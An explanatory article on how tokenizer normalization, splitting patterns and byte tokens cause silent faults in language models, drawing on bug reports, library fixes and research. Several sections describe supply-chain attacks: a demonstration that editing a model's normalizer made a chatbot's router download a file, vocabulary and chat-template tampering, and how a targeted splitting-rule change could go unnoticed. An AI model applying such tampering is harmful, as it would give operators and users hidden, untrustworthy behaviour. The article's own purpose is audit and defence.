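During training, SentencePiece compiles the replacement table and stores it inside the model file, so the rules used in training stay with the tokenizer. The source code of *sentencepiece-rs 0.2.2*, an independent reimplementation on docs.rs, shows that the compiled table is a binary lookup tree followed by a block of replacement bytes. A reviewer can't read it by eye, and an ordinary comparison of two versions reveals only that some bytes differ. Converting the tokenizer to `tokenizer.json` does not help much, because the table then appears as one long encoded string in an otherwise readable file.

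Reviewers used to have few ways to inspect the normalization rules embedded in a SentencePiece model. In the documentation for version 0.2.1, *Use custom normalization rule* describes a command that applies the embedded rules to a text file. The output shows how the rules change that text, but not how they would change any other. The current documentation also describes a `decompile` function, which turns the table of rules back into a list of replacements. A reviewer can compare that list with the published default and examine each difference.

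The Python normalizer switches off the three space settings unless the caller turns them on, even if the model file has them on. Anyone who tests the rules from Python may therefore see text that differs from what the tokenizer processes.

Byte-level tokenizers, which can represent any input as bytes, need a normalizer less. According to paultendo's *confusable llm attack vectors*, OpenAI's tiktoken library, which handles text for GPT-4o and GPT-5, applies none. The one-character é and the two-character é then produce different tokens, and the model has to learn from its training data that they mean the same thing. Alibaba's Qwen models apply NFC first. Only one of the tokenizer families for which Zhang and Cao built their fast GPU method needed NFC. Another family they examined has a normalizer that erases all whitespace structure, so they could not apply their method of reusing old tokens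 to it.

It is hard to establish how much the choice of normalization rules affects a model's quality. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained fourteen models that were identical except for their tokenizers, whose normalization rules varied. All of them performed poorly on decorative Unicode text such as enclosed letters. But the tokenizers also differed in vocabulary and algorithm, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of normalization.

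In a larger experiment, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026, *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*) trained models of 1.27 billion parameters with 54 tokenizers and measured bits per byte, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Some of the tokenizers used NFC, and others used NFD or no Unicode normalization. In all 31 languages, scores varied more between tokenizers than between training runs with different random seeds. But the tokenizers also differed in algorithm, splitting rules and training data, so here too the variation cannot be attributed to normalization.

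The benefit is clearer for rules written for particular scripts. *Multilingual Tokenization through the Lens of Indian Languages* (2025) tested such rules on 17 languages and found that they changed up to 6% of the unique words in a widely used dataset. The number of tokens per word fell slightly but consistently across languages and vocabulary sizes. Removing normalizers would make tokenizers easier to audit but give up small gains like this one.

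### Why the original text does not reveal the change

Every later step works on the normalizer's output, so none can recover what the normalizer removed. If a tokenizer applies NFKC to 2⁵, pretokenization receives the ordinary digits 25, BPE may join them into a single token, and the model answers a question about twenty-five instead of two to the fifth power.

Skipping the normalizer a model was trained with also causes problems. SentencePiece learns its vocabulary from normalized text, so characters that the rules would have replaced may have no token of their own. The tokenizer then breaks them into bytes or treats them as unknown.

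A chat application typically logs the message before normalization. In the example above, the log would contain 2⁵ and a strange answer, and an investigator would probably blame the model. If the application also logged token IDs, the investigator could decode them with a trusted copy of the vocabulary and see "25". The IDs do not preserve what the user typed, so the investigator needs both records, along with the tokenizer version.

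The same model can also receive different text depending on the program that runs it. *Inference-Engine Fingerprinting Attacks are Practical* (2026) reports that vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM, three widely used serving programs, apply Qwen's NFC setting because they use Hugging Face's tokenizer, while llama.cpp and Ollama ignore it. The Korean syllable 한, for example, is one code point (three bytes) in NFC and three code points (nine bytes) in NFD. If an application sends Korean text in NFD to llama.cpp without normalizing it first, the model receives many more tokens than it would for the same text in NFC.

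The extra tokens cost money and use up the context window, but the text looks normal on screen. *The African Language Tax* (2026), a study of tokenization costs, suggests that inconsistent normalization could double the token count for scripts with many diacritics. The doubling is an untested possibility, which the paper gives as a reason to compare NFC with NFD.

### The same rules with different Unicode data

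A normalizer also depends on tables of character data, which change with each version of Unicode. The Unicode Consortium's stability policy requires that normalizing a string give the same result in every version since 4.1 that has assigned all the string's characters. Results can still differ when a version lacks some of them. A program with Unicode 5.0 tables has no data for the characters added in version 5.1, so it may leave them in a form that a newer program would change.

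Because of the policy, most upgrades cause no trouble and the exceptions are hard to find. Mismatches between Gigatoken and the reference tokenizer give an idea of how rare disagreements over Unicode data are. They occurred in about 1.3 of every 100 million comparisons across 11 tokenizer families, so a service processing a billion documents a day would see about 13 a day.

Zhang and Cao attribute these mismatches to differing Unicode versions, but they do not say that the normalization tables were at fault. In a similar problem in their own components, the outdated tables were the ones that classify characters as letters, numbers and so on, which pretokenization uses. The evidence therefore shows that Unicode data can make two tokenizers produce different tokens from the same text, but not how often normalization is responsible. The low rate applies only to ordinary documents, and text deliberately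 filled with newly added characters could produce mismatches far more often.

### A clean-up step that outlived its purpose

Some tokenizer software also rewrites text after decoding. BERT's tokenizer does not record the spaces around punctuation, so joining its tokens produces text such as "Hello , world !". To fix this, Hugging Face's Transformers library had a clean-up step that deleted the space before certain punctuation marks.

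BPE tokenizers don't need the clean-up, because a space is part of the token that follows it. If the decoded text has a space before a full stop, the model generated it. Transformers could still apply the clean-up to BPE output, and the configuration that came with Meta's Llama 3 had it switched on. This can introduce errors into text that the model generated correctly. The clean-up would remove the space that French normally has before an exclamation mark. It would also change `git add .`, which tells the version-control program Git to include everything in the current folder, to `git add.`, which doesn't work.

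In 2026, a fix to Transformers made the library skip the clean-up step for BPE tokenizers, even when a developer's settings request it. The library's developers call the step "fundamentally wrong for BPE". Because some existing programs may rely on the old behaviour, they added an option to restore it, `clean_up_tokenization_spaces_even_though_its_wrong_for_bpe`. They also added a test that loads the real Llama 3 tokenizer to catch the fault if a later change brings it back, but the test runs only when a developer asks for the slow tests.

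The fault involved no attacker, and most of the damage was probably trivial. But it shows how a rule written for one tokenizer can remain in shared code and alter the output of models that appeared years later, without giving a person who reads "Hello!" any reason to suspect that the model wrote "Hello !".

### Two cases of hijacked accounts

Outside language models, inconsistent normalization has let people take over other users' accounts. Spotify described one such case in 2013. It allowed usernames in any script and converted each to a standard form, so that "BigBird" and "bigbird" could not belong to different people. Its code relied on the conversion being idempotent, meaning that applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once.

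For some characters, applying the conversion twice gave a different result from applying it once. If someone registered "bigbird" in small raised capitals, the first conversion produced "BIGBIRD" and a second produced "bigbird". Spotify converted the name only once when the person registered or requested a password reset, so it treated the account as new and sent the reset link to the new account's owner. When that person followed the link, Spotify converted the name again and changed the password of the real "bigbird".

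Spotify suspended registrations within hours and later began rejecting any name whose converted form changes when converted again. The company found a handful of compromised accounts.

Spotify used a conversion function from Twisted, a networking framework, and that function used the Unicode data in Python's standard library. The function was designed only for Unicode 3.2. Under Python 2.4, it correctly raised an error on newer characters. A library change in Python 2.5 removed the error, so the function accepted those characters and converted them incorrectly. The flaw appeared even though nobody at Spotify or Twisted had edited the conversion code. Tokenizer libraries also get their Unicode data from packages that other people maintain and upgrade.

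Django, a popular web framework, had a related flaw in its password-reset form (CVE-2019-19844). The form ignored case when it looked up an email address. Unicode's rules for changing case can make two different characters equal, so an attacker could enter their own address and have it match a victim's. Django then sent the reset link to the attacker's address instead of the one on file. Django's maintainers learned of the problem through a public report of a similar flaw at GitHub.

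Django now rechecks each match with a stricter comparison, taken from the Unicode Consortium's Technical Report #36, and sends the link only to the address stored in its database. The second change is more robust because it protects the account owner even if the comparison fails again.

In both cases the harm came from inconsistent decisions about whether two strings were the same, and a safety filter that normalizes text differently from the model it protects creates a similar inconsistency. Spotify's test is also useful for tokenizers because a custom table, unlike the four Unicode forms, may not be idempotent. For instance, one rule might turn A into B and another turn B into C. Chat systems can easily apply such a table twice, because a model may repeat normalized text in its answer, which the application sends through the tokenizer again with the next message.

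### A deliberately altered normalizer

*When Tokenizers Drift*, published in October 2025 by Verma and Zhang of the security company Trend Micro, demonstrates normalizer tampering. The researchers copied the repository of TinyLlama, a small open chat model, and edited the normalizer entry in its `tokenizer.json` without changing the weights. They then used the model in a customer-support chatbot whose replies went to a router, a program that reads a model's output and decides which tools to run. A "yes" in the conversation led the router to download EICAR, a harmless standard file for testing antivirus software. The researchers blurred the altered rules in their published screenshots.

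The demonstration shows that editing the normalizer alone can lead to an action the operator did not intend. However, it depended on a router that ran any reply formatted as an executable command, without checking where the command came from or whether the user had approved it. Such a router would be dangerous even with an untampered model, since anyone who could get the model to write a command could have it run.

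Verma and Zhang report no success rate, so their demonstration does not show how reliably the attack works. In Hugging Face's library, a normalizer acts only on input text, so its effect on a reply depends on how the model responds to the altered input. That makes it harder to control than a vocabulary edit. In *Tokenizer Tampering*, written for the security company HiddenLayer, Divyanshu (2026) changed the text of individual tokens in the vocabulary, not the normalizer.

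Verma and Zhang found that tampering could roughly double the number of tokens per character, but they measured this in a separate experiment on five small models, where they altered the merge rules rather than the normalization rules.

Verma and Zhang describe malicious uploads to public model hubs as a real risk, though the only altered normalizer they present is their own. Their demonstration did not test tampering with SentencePiece's compiled table, so that risk is inferred from how the file works. The format clearly permits such tampering, because the table can replace or delete any sequence of characters, and a change there would be harder to notice than one in the readable entry they edited.

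## Pretokenization rules and faults that went unnoticed

Unlike normalization, pretokenization normally leaves the characters unchanged, but splitting text in the wrong place can still give the model unfamiliar tokens for a familiar word. These errors are hard to see because the tokens decode to exactly what the user typed. One such error may have stayed in a popular model's files for about eight months.

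### How a splitting pattern works

Many current splitting patterns descend from the regular expression that OpenAI wrote for GPT-2. *SuperBPE* (2025), a paper on tokens that span several words, describes how later patterns grew more complex. GPT-3.5's pattern limits number tokens to three digits and lets one punctuation mark join the start of a word, presumably so that common code strings such as `.get` can be single tokens. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 use closely related patterns.

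*Peek2* (Zai and Klampanos, 2026), a faster reimplementation, breaks the pattern into a list of alternatives. The software tries them in order, takes the first one that matches, cuts the text after the match and starts again from there. The table shows Llama 3's version applied to the sentence "She'll pay 12345 dollars."

| Piece, in order | What it matches | Chunks in the example |
|---|---|---|
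| Contractions | an apostrophe followed by s, t, d, m, ll, re or ve, in capitals or lower case | "'ll" |
| Words | a run of letters, with at most one space or symbol before it | "She", " pay", " dollars" |
| Numbers | one to three digits | "123", "45" |
| Punctuation | a run of other symbols, with at most one space before it and any line breaks after it | "." |
| Whitespace | line breaks and leftover spaces | " " |

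The space before 12345 becomes its own chunk because neither the number piece nor any earlier piece can match it. When several spaces precede a word, the whitespace piece matches all but the last, which joins the word. Chinese has no spaces between words, so the word piece can match a whole clause.

The contraction piece is largely a leftover from GPT-2, whose pattern kept letters and punctuation apart and so needed a separate rule for "'ll". Llama 3's pattern lets one symbol stay attached to the letters after it, as *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (2025) notes, so the word piece would produce "'ll" anyway. The contraction piece now makes a difference mainly when it splits text wrongly. It doesn't distinguish an apostrophe from an opening quotation mark, so in Zai and Klampanos's example it splits "'Does" at the start of a quoted question into "'D" and "oes".

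Zai and Klampanos deliberately kept this error in their version because a replacement needs "bug-for-bug compatibility" with the tokenizer used in training. Correcting the pattern might require retraining the tokenizer or even the model.

### Why tokens cannot cross a cut

*TokEval* (2026), a suite of tokenizer tests, points out that a token can be at most one chunk long because BPE joins symbols only within a chunk. This limits which tokens a tokenizer can learn. Llama 3's pattern, for example, rules out a token for "2024", however often the year appears in the training text. Altıntaş and colleagues note that "we'll" can be a single token in BLOOM because BLOOM's pattern does not split off contractions.

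After training, the pattern limits which tokens in the vocabulary the tokenizer can output. If the pattern makes an extra cut inside a word, the tokenizer can't output the token for the whole word and has to build it from smaller pieces. A missing cut usually does less harm, because a vocabulary learned with that cut contains no token that spans it.

The pretokenization pattern largely determines the vocabulary. *How Much is Enough?* (2025) found that all three tokenization algorithms it examined tend to turn the most frequent chunks into single tokens. This partly explains why adding more training text eventually changes a vocabulary very little.

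The choice of pattern seems to matter less to the finished model, as long as developers use the same one throughout. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) compared several patterns for Arabic in a small Llama model and found only minor differences in accuracy. But the best scores on two of the tests were just 0.27 and 0.24, which left little room for differences to appear. The pattern may matter more for arithmetic, since *SuperBPE* cites earlier work in which how digits were grouped had a significant effect.

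### The wrong pattern in Mistral Small 3.1

Mistral AI distributed Mistral Small 3.1 with two files describing the same tokenizer. The company's own library, mistral-common, uses `tekken.json`, while Hugging Face's software uses `tokenizer.json`. Mistral AI's *Fixing Mistral-Common vs Hugging Face Tokenizer Mismatch* reports that the two files contained different splitting patterns and that the one in `tokenizer.json` was wrong.

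The wrong pattern is identical to Llama 3's, which llama.cpp preserves as a comment in its source code. It is a valid pattern that works properly with the model it belongs to, so nobody could have found the error by examining the pattern alone. Mistral demonstrates the difference with the word 'The' in single quotation marks:

| Pattern | Chunks | Tokens | IDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's own | `'The` and `'` | `'`, `The`, `'` | 1, 1039, 1784, 1039 |
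| The one in `tokenizer.json` | `'T`, `he` and `'` | `'`, `T`, `he`, `'` | 1, 1039, 1084, 1268, 1039 |

ID 1 marks the start of the sequence. Mistral's pattern has no rule for contractions, so the whole word stays in one chunk and BPE can form the token "The". The wrong pattern treats 'T as the end of a word like "can't" and splits the text after it, so the model receives five IDs instead of four.

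Mistral found a discrepancy in less than 1% of tokens but did not describe the text it measured. The two patterns suggest that the errors were unevenly spread. Python programs often put text in single quotation marks, and the wrong pattern splits 'data' after the d. The error rate was probably much higher in Hindi, which writes most vowels inside a word as combining marks. The part of Mistral's pattern that matches words includes these marks, but the same part of the wrong pattern does not, so it splits हिन्दी, the name of the language, into four chunks instead of keeping it as one.

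Other differences were probably harmless. Mistral's pattern makes every digit a separate chunk, while the wrong one groups up to three digits. But a vocabulary learned from single digits has no multi-digit tokens, so BPE keeps each digit as its own token under either pattern.

The model's name dates it to March 2025, and Hugging Face released a fix that November. If the file was wrong from the start, the error lasted about eight months. An earlier Mistral model, Nemo, had a similar problem. In *use_fast=False tokenizer broken*, a user shows that one of the two tokenizer implementations in Transformers encoded a test string as four tokens, while the other produced eleven because it used an old splitting pattern.

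Mistral warned that anyone who had used Hugging Face's tokenizer to train a model based on Small 3.1 before the fix had loaded a "broken" tokenizer. The company expected further training to reduce the effect, perhaps with slower progress and weaker results. The fix is a problem for those models because they have partly adjusted to the wrong tokens. Their owners can restore the pattern the original model learned or keep the one used in the latest training, but they would have to test each model to find out which works better.

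Two people in the same discussion asked whether Alibaba had trained Qwen3 with the broken tokenizer, and Mistral's reply did not settle the question. Similar patterns are weak evidence of a fault. Qwen2's pattern differs from Llama 3's only in how it groups digits, according to llama.cpp's *unicode : add custom Qwen2 regex handler to fix segfault*, so the Qwen family's patterns should resemble the one in the wrong Mistral file even without a fault.

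### A fix that caused new errors

Hugging Face's *Releases* lists the Mistral fix in version 4.57.2 of Transformers, dated November 24, 2025. The next day the company released 4.57.3 to fix a "hidden bug" in loading models from local files. It said that its automatic tests had missed the bug and that it would withdraw 4.57.2 because many users were affected. Version 4.57.4 then changed the new check for Mistral models because the check interfered with offline loading, according to release notes reproduced in CodSpeed's *Performance History*.

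The library also began to warn users about the incorrect pattern, including many who had no Mistral model. One person in the Mistral discussion had seen the message "a few thousand times" while using a Llama 3 tokenizer, for which the flagged pattern is correct.

On the page for Laguna XS-2.1, a model from the company Poolside, a user explained how such false alarms arise. In version 5.12.1 of Transformers, the check flags any model loaded from a local folder if its configuration file lacks a version field. For a model loaded by name from the Hugging Face hub, the check looks only for a tag that identifies a Mistral base model. The Laguna files therefore trigger a warning only when they are loaded locally.

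To follow the warning, users set `fix_mistral_regex=True`, which replaces the first splitting step in the file. In Laguna's file, the first step handles line breaks and the suspect pattern comes second, so the option replaces the line-break step with Mistral's pattern and leaves the suspect pattern in place. With the option on, the user's test phrase became nine IDs instead of eight.

The user could not tell whether Poolside had trained Laguna with the suspect pattern, but the token IDs in the report suggest that it had. Laguna's published tokenizer encodes "HelloWorld" as one token. Mistral's pattern splits the text before the capital W, so BPE could not have learned that token with it. The published file was therefore probably correct, and following the warning's advice would have damaged a working tokenizer. Even so, *Toke(n)icer*, a package that repairs tokenizers automatically, listed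 a sibling model, Laguna S 2.1, among the affected ones in July 2026.

Other splitting errors came from the library's own code. In *Auto detect wrong mapping models*, Transformers developer ArthurZucker (2026) listed "a few issues we did not catch" in February 2026, including a splitting rule missing from the tokenizer class for Google's Gemma models. *Toke(n)icer*'s changelog for October 2026 describes a fault that affected some Llama-3-style models loaded from a local folder. Transformers ignored part of a correct `tokenizer.json` and gave the models a tokenizer class with a different built-in splitting rule, so every word lost the space before it.

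### Llama 3 files without a pretokenizer type

Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, and people soon converted it to GGUF to run it in llama.cpp. Many of those files did not record which splitting pattern the model needed, so llama.cpp split the text by a default rule, even though the weights and vocabulary came from the genuine model.

The repair, llama.cpp's *llama : improve BPE pre-processing + LLaMA 3 and Deepseek support* (2024), combined 61 commits. It added Llama 3's pattern to the program, a field for the pretokenizer type to the file, and a script that generates tokenizer fingerprints for the converter. It also added tests for several models' vocabularies and for numbers, text that two patterns can easily split differently.

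Updating llama.cpp did not repair existing model files, which still lacked the pre-tokenizer type. For these files, the new version could only use the default and print a warning, which the user smcleod quotes in *Have these quants had their pre-tokenizer fixed?*: "GENERATION QUALITY WILL BE DEGRADED!" The warning also advised users to regenerate the file. In *improve BPE pre-processing + LLaMA 3 and Deepseek support*, the user hus960 pointed out that a public conversion service also needed rebuilding before it could apply the fix. Correct output therefore required an updated version of llama.cpp and a model file regenerated with an updated converter.

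Llama.cpp's warning was clear and accurate, unlike the later one about Mistral. But it appeared in the program's log, so people using the model through another application might never have seen it. Developers also added it only after they knew about the fault. Before the repair, the program could not detect that a type was missing.

The episode also made people quick to blame the tokenizer for other problems. In May 2024, Sneakr reported in *Llama3 GGUF conversion with merged LORA Adapter seems to lose training data* that an adapted Llama 3 model had lost part of its training in conversion. The model kept its new style and humour but again identified itself as Meta's Llama. The problem also occurred with 16-bit weights, so lower numerical precision did not explain it.

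Users suspected the splitting pattern. In *You think you could re-quant with the regex fix?*, they shared instructions for editing the pattern in `tokenizer.json` or compiling llama.cpp with a different one, and one user reported that the second method worked. Another participant, who planned to remake the GGUF files, later said the actual fix was "on the generation side of things". *llama 3 bug found with gguf losing data* links to a later post whose title also suggests that llama.cpp's tokenizer was probably not at fault. Some users had therefore followed strangers' advice to alter a tokenizer that may have been working correctly. An attacker could exploit the same willingness to install unofficial fixes.

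### A missing tokenizer that raised no error

*KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a case in which the tokenizer was missing. KinyaMed is an experimental classifier for sorting patients' messages in Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda, by medical urgency. Nobody has used it with patients.

Bayizere loaded a model folder that contained no tokenizer files. The software raised no error, supplied a five-token vocabulary, and mapped every word to the "unknown" token. The classifier could no longer distinguish messages by their words, so it gave the answer it tended to give without any information. Its probabilities were well formed, repeated runs gave the same result, and the labels were in the right order.

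Bayizere first mistook this for a training failure in which a model always chooses the same class. The real cause emerged only because the results contradicted an earlier record of the model's predictions. No measurement of the outputs alone could have distinguished the two explanations.

Bayizere's test program now measures the vocabulary size and the share of unknown tokens, and stops if either is wrong. The size check is easy to run and would have caught this fault, since the model has vectors for 250,002 tokens and the loaded vocabulary had five. It would not have caught the Mistral error, because a wrong splitting pattern doesn't change the vocabulary and still produces valid tokens. A chatbot without its tokenizer would probably also reveal the fault through irrelevant replies, but a classifier with three possible labels always returns a plausible answer.

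### Whether someone could do this on purpose

Nobody appears to have published an attack that works by altering splitting rules. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists "tokenizer manipulation" as a supply chain risk and mentions that a tokenizer can change how dangerous strings are divided, but describes no experiment. Published attacks use other parts of the package. *BadTemplate* (2026) alters the chat template, *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026) exploits vocabulary transfer between models, and Verma and Zhang edited normalization and merge rules.

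The accidents are good evidence that a wrong splitting rule can escape notice. The Mistral pattern was in an official file, most text was unaffected, and a log of decoded text could not show the error. A deliberate change of the same size might go unnoticed for as long. A reviewer who found another model's pattern in the file would probably assume a conversion mistake rather than sabotage.

These faults are much weaker evidence about what an attacker could gain. Moving a cut changes which tokens represent a word, but the tokens still spell the same word, so it cannot turn "approve" into "reject" as a vocabulary edit might. The model would most likely handle some text slightly worse, which might suit a saboteur but gives no control over the model's answers. None of these faults had a hidden trigger, and none was a test of whether an unusual split could make a model behave in a chosen way.

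A targeted change could also be harder to find than these accidents. Mistral's error affected every quoted 'The', so one comparison between the two libraries was enough to expose it. A rule that misfired only on a rare string would pass that comparison unless the test included the string. The known cases include only faults that someone eventually noticed, so a wrong rule could last longer than eight months.

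## Byte fallback and glitch tokens

After pretokenization, the tokenizer has to encode every character in each chunk, including any missing from its training text. Unicode 16.0 has 154,998 characters, more than the 128,256 entries in Llama 3's vocabulary, so tokenizers use bytes to encode characters that don't have their own tokens. This covers all text, but it also adds vocabulary entries that rarely or never appear in a model's training data, and models can behave erratically on them.

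### Two ways to cover every character

A tokenizer with byte fallback starts from whole characters. Its vocabulary contains characters, groups of characters, and 256 extra tokens that each stand for one byte. If a character has no token, the tokenizer outputs one token for each of the character's bytes. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the multiocular O, a letter that appears in a single 15th-century manuscript. Gemma 3's tokenizer represents it with three byte tokens and uses ordinary tokens for the letters around it.

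Byte-level BPE needs no fallback, because its merges start from bytes.

Firestone and colleagues list Llama 1 and 2, Mistral, Gemma 1 to 3 and Phi-3 as byte-fallback models. Their byte-level group includes Qwen, OLMo and OpenAI's models since GPT-2. Most developers keep the same type of tokenizer from one generation to the next, but Meta switched to byte-level tokens with Llama 3. The researchers knew of no experiment comparing the two approaches in otherwise identical models.

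A tokenizer can also lack both protections. *TokEval* points out that Hugging Face's tokenizers library leaves byte fallback off by default. Without it, a character-based tokenizer usually replaces a character outside its vocabulary with an "unknown" token, as happened to every word in the KinyaMed case.

### One symbol in three bytes

In UTF-8, the first byte of a character shows how many bytes the character has, and every later byte begins with the bits 10. The x's in the table stand for the bits of the code point. The last column lists the valid first bytes in hexadecimal.

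| Length | Binary pattern | First byte in valid text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 byte | 0xxxxxxx | 00 to 7F |
| 2 bytes | 110xxxxx 10xxxxxx | C2 to DF |
| 3 bytes | 1110xxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx | E0 to EF |
| 4 bytes | 11110xxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx | F0 to F4 |

The mathematical symbol ∀ ("for all") is U+2200, or 0010001000000000 in binary. UTF-8 divides these 16 bits into groups of four, six and six and puts them into the three-byte pattern. The result is 11100010 10001000 10000000, or E2 88 80 in hexadecimal.

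Thirteen byte values never occur in valid UTF-8. C0 and C1 could only begin two-byte versions of ASCII characters, which the standard forbids because those characters already have a one-byte form. F5, F6 and F7 could only begin code points above Unicode's upper limit, U+10FFFF. F8 to FF match none of UTF-8's byte patterns. Many vocabularies include tokens for these thirteen bytes anyway, and the model learns nothing about them because they never appear in its training text.

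The opposite mistake is to leave out a byte that text can contain. Three tokenizers trained for *TokEval* lacked some byte values because the training software adds a byte only if it occurs in the sample, and the sample was entirely English. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024), a study of badly trained tokens, found that the code model StarCoder2 has no token for the byte F1. If F1 appears in the input, the tokenizer replaces it with the end-of-text marker, so user input becomes a control token. This should rarely matter, since F1 only begins code points to which Unicode has not yet assigned characters.

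### Tokens that hold part of a character

Byte-level BPE ignores character boundaries when it counts adjacent bytes. The symbols ∀, ∃, ∈ and 61 others share their first two bytes, E2 88, so a tokenizer may learn to join those two into one token and leave the third byte in another. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) calls such pieces incomplete tokens and counts 1,224 in Llama 3.1's vocabulary, 1,320 in Qwen2.5's and 2,956 in Cohere's Command-R's.

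A model can generate the first bytes of a character without the bytes that complete it. Firestone and colleagues prove that if a vocabulary contains even one token that is not valid UTF-8 by itself, the model can generate invalid text, for example by outputting that token alone. Byte fallback does not prevent this, because its tokens for the single bytes 0x80 to 0xFF are also invalid by themselves.

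Software that decodes the output can stop with an error, drop the invalid bytes, or replace them with the replacement character U+FFFD, often shown as a question mark in a black diamond. Deployed tokenizers usually replace them. The Unicode standard strongly discourages dropping them silently, because the text on either side then joins and may change meaning. Firestone and colleagues consider this warning especially relevant to programs that run code written by a model.

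Valid output can also break if software decodes it too early. Chat applications usually display an answer as the model generates it. If ∀ arrives as two tokens and the application decodes each one separately, the user sees two replacement characters instead of the symbol. A user reported missing and garbled characters in Hugging Face's serving program in 2023, and vLLM, OpenLLM and SGLang had similar faults. Their developers solved the problem in much the same way, by holding back the text until the character is complete.

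Tools that force a model's output to follow a grammar had a related problem. SynCode, for example, checked characters instead of bytes, so it could not handle part of a character. Firestone and colleagues tested it by asking a model to answer each of 100 tweets with one emoji. The old version crashed every time. After they rewrote it to check bytes, it never crashed, and the model chose the right emoji 62% of the time.

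Incomplete tokens also make it harder to work out from a text log which tokens a model generated. In *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, Yan and Murawaki (2025) had three models write in English, Japanese and Chinese, then tokenized the results again. Between 34% and 66% of the 400-token texts came back with at least one different token, although less than 0.5% of all tokens were mismatched. In the Japanese and Chinese models, more than 80% of the tokens that caused a mismatch when they were generated no longer did so by the end of the text. Both models often generated parts of characters, which later tokens could complete.

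Byte tokens have also caused errors on the input side. In 2024, llama.cpp's *llama : fix pre-tokenization of non-special added tokens* corrected the "wrong pre-tokenization of byte tokens" and about a dozen other faults. It also made llama.cpp tokenize almost all text correctly for Google's Gemma models, including HTML tags and runs of spaces, but only after users converted those models again. A Falcon test case added in the same change still failed. Like the gaps in StarCoder2 and the streaming errors, these were programming mistakes, not attacks.

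### Unfamiliar pairs of well-trained tokens

An incomplete token can only appear next to another token that supplies the missing bytes, so it occurs in a narrow range of contexts. Jang and colleagues suspected that this would make such tokens unreliable beside tokens they don't usually appear with, even if each token was common in the training data.

To test this, the researchers paired incomplete tokens that together form valid text but mix characters from different scripts, which is unlikely in ordinary writing. They kept only pairs whose decoded text the tokenizer turned back into the same two IDs. They also excluded the less well-trained half of each vocabulary, so that poor training of the individual tokens would not explain the results. They then gave each model four prompts that required it to repeat the phrase, and counted a failure only if it got all four wrong.

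For comparison, the study built pairs of complete tokens with similar levels of training. It also repeated the original test with the same phrases split at character boundaries, so that no token contained part of a character. It used 100 pairs per model, except for Mistral-Nemo, which had 71.

| Model | Failures with incomplete tokens | Failures with complete tokens | Failures with the same phrases split at character boundaries |
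|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| Exaone 3.0 | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command-R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The last column is the most informative because only the token IDs changed, while the characters and the model stayed the same. Failures fell by 35% to 98% in four of the five models, even though the new sequences were longer and the tokenizer would never produce them by itself. Command-R did slightly worse, and the researchers could not explain why.

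These rates apply to nonsense phrases chosen to cause failures, so they do not indicate how often ordinary users would see one. The practical concern is data that a model has to copy exactly, such as usernames and variable names in code. Jang and colleagues recommend removing incomplete tokens from a vocabulary or preventing BPE from joining bytes across character boundaries, but developers must make either change before training the model.

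Models usually cope when a tokenizer splits familiar text in an unusual way. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) compared models' performance on ordinary tasks under different tokenizations of the same input and found them largely robust. Problems come from particular tokens and combinations that the model has learned little about, rather than from a different choice of IDs in itself.

### How glitch tokens arise

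In a 2023 series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins described tokens that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave strangely. They named the series after the best known of these tokens, "SolidGoldMagikarp". *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) reports that Rumbelow noticed the strange tokens had vectors close to the average of the whole vocabulary.

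GPT-4 had similar tokens. The programmer Simon Willison described one that probably contained the username of a Reddit user who had posted 163,477 times in a forum devoted to counting. When someone asked GPT-4 to repeat the name, it produced a different string of letters.

The username probably became a token because it was common in the text OpenAI used to build the vocabulary. If developers then train a model on text that lacks such posts, the model has a token for the name but almost no examples of its use. The token's row in the model's vector table stays close to its starting value or shrinks towards zero, and the rest of the network gets little training in how to process it. Land and Bartolo call these tokens under-trained.

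BPE training also leaves fragments in the vocabulary, because it keeps the intermediate pieces of a long token even if they almost never occur outside the finished word. A single document can be enough to create a token. Land and Bartolo could trace several odd tokens in StarCoder2 to their sources because its developers had published the text they used for their tokenizer. One group came from a file that repeated a long string of placeholder text to demonstrate long variable names in Java, and another came from a list of answers to a word game in Swiss German dialects. Nothing in these sources suggests that anyone planted the tokens, whereas security researchers have deliberately created others by editing vocabularies.

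### Finding them from the weights

Before 2024, researchers had no reliable automatic way to find under-trained tokens across many models. Land and Bartolo proposed a three-step method.

The software first decodes every token and encodes the result again. If a different ID comes back, ordinary text can never produce the original token. This step alone uncovered several mistakes. More than 1,400 emoji tokens in Cohere's Command R models were unreachable, and Gemma's tokenizer was splitting HTML tags that had their own tokens, a mistake Google's team then fixed.

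The software then ranks the remaining tokens by how under-trained they appear. Most models use separate tables for input and output. During training, a common technique called weight decay pulls all the numbers in a table slightly towards zero, and only the numbers for tokens that occur in the text move back. A short input vector therefore suggests that the token is rare.

Other models use one table for both purposes, which requires a different measure. Let *u* be the average vector of some tokens that the model is known not to use, such as those for impossible bytes. The score of token *i*, with vector *e*ᵢ, is the cosine distance

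1 − (*e*ᵢ · *u*) / (‖*e*ᵢ‖ ‖*u*‖).

A score near zero means that the token's vector points in the same direction as those of the unused tokens.

In the last step, the software tests the most suspicious 2% of tokens with prompts that strongly encourage the model to repeat them. It confirms a token as under-trained if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more.

Land and Bartolo checked the method on OLMo, whose training data is public, and found that the scores closely tracked how often each token had appeared. When they tested nearly all of OLMo's tokens instead of only the top 2%, the number of confirmed tokens rose from 175 to just 191. The shortcut had therefore found most of them. A selection of their counts shows how much the numbers vary:

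| Model | Source of the tokenizer | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | its own | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 200 |
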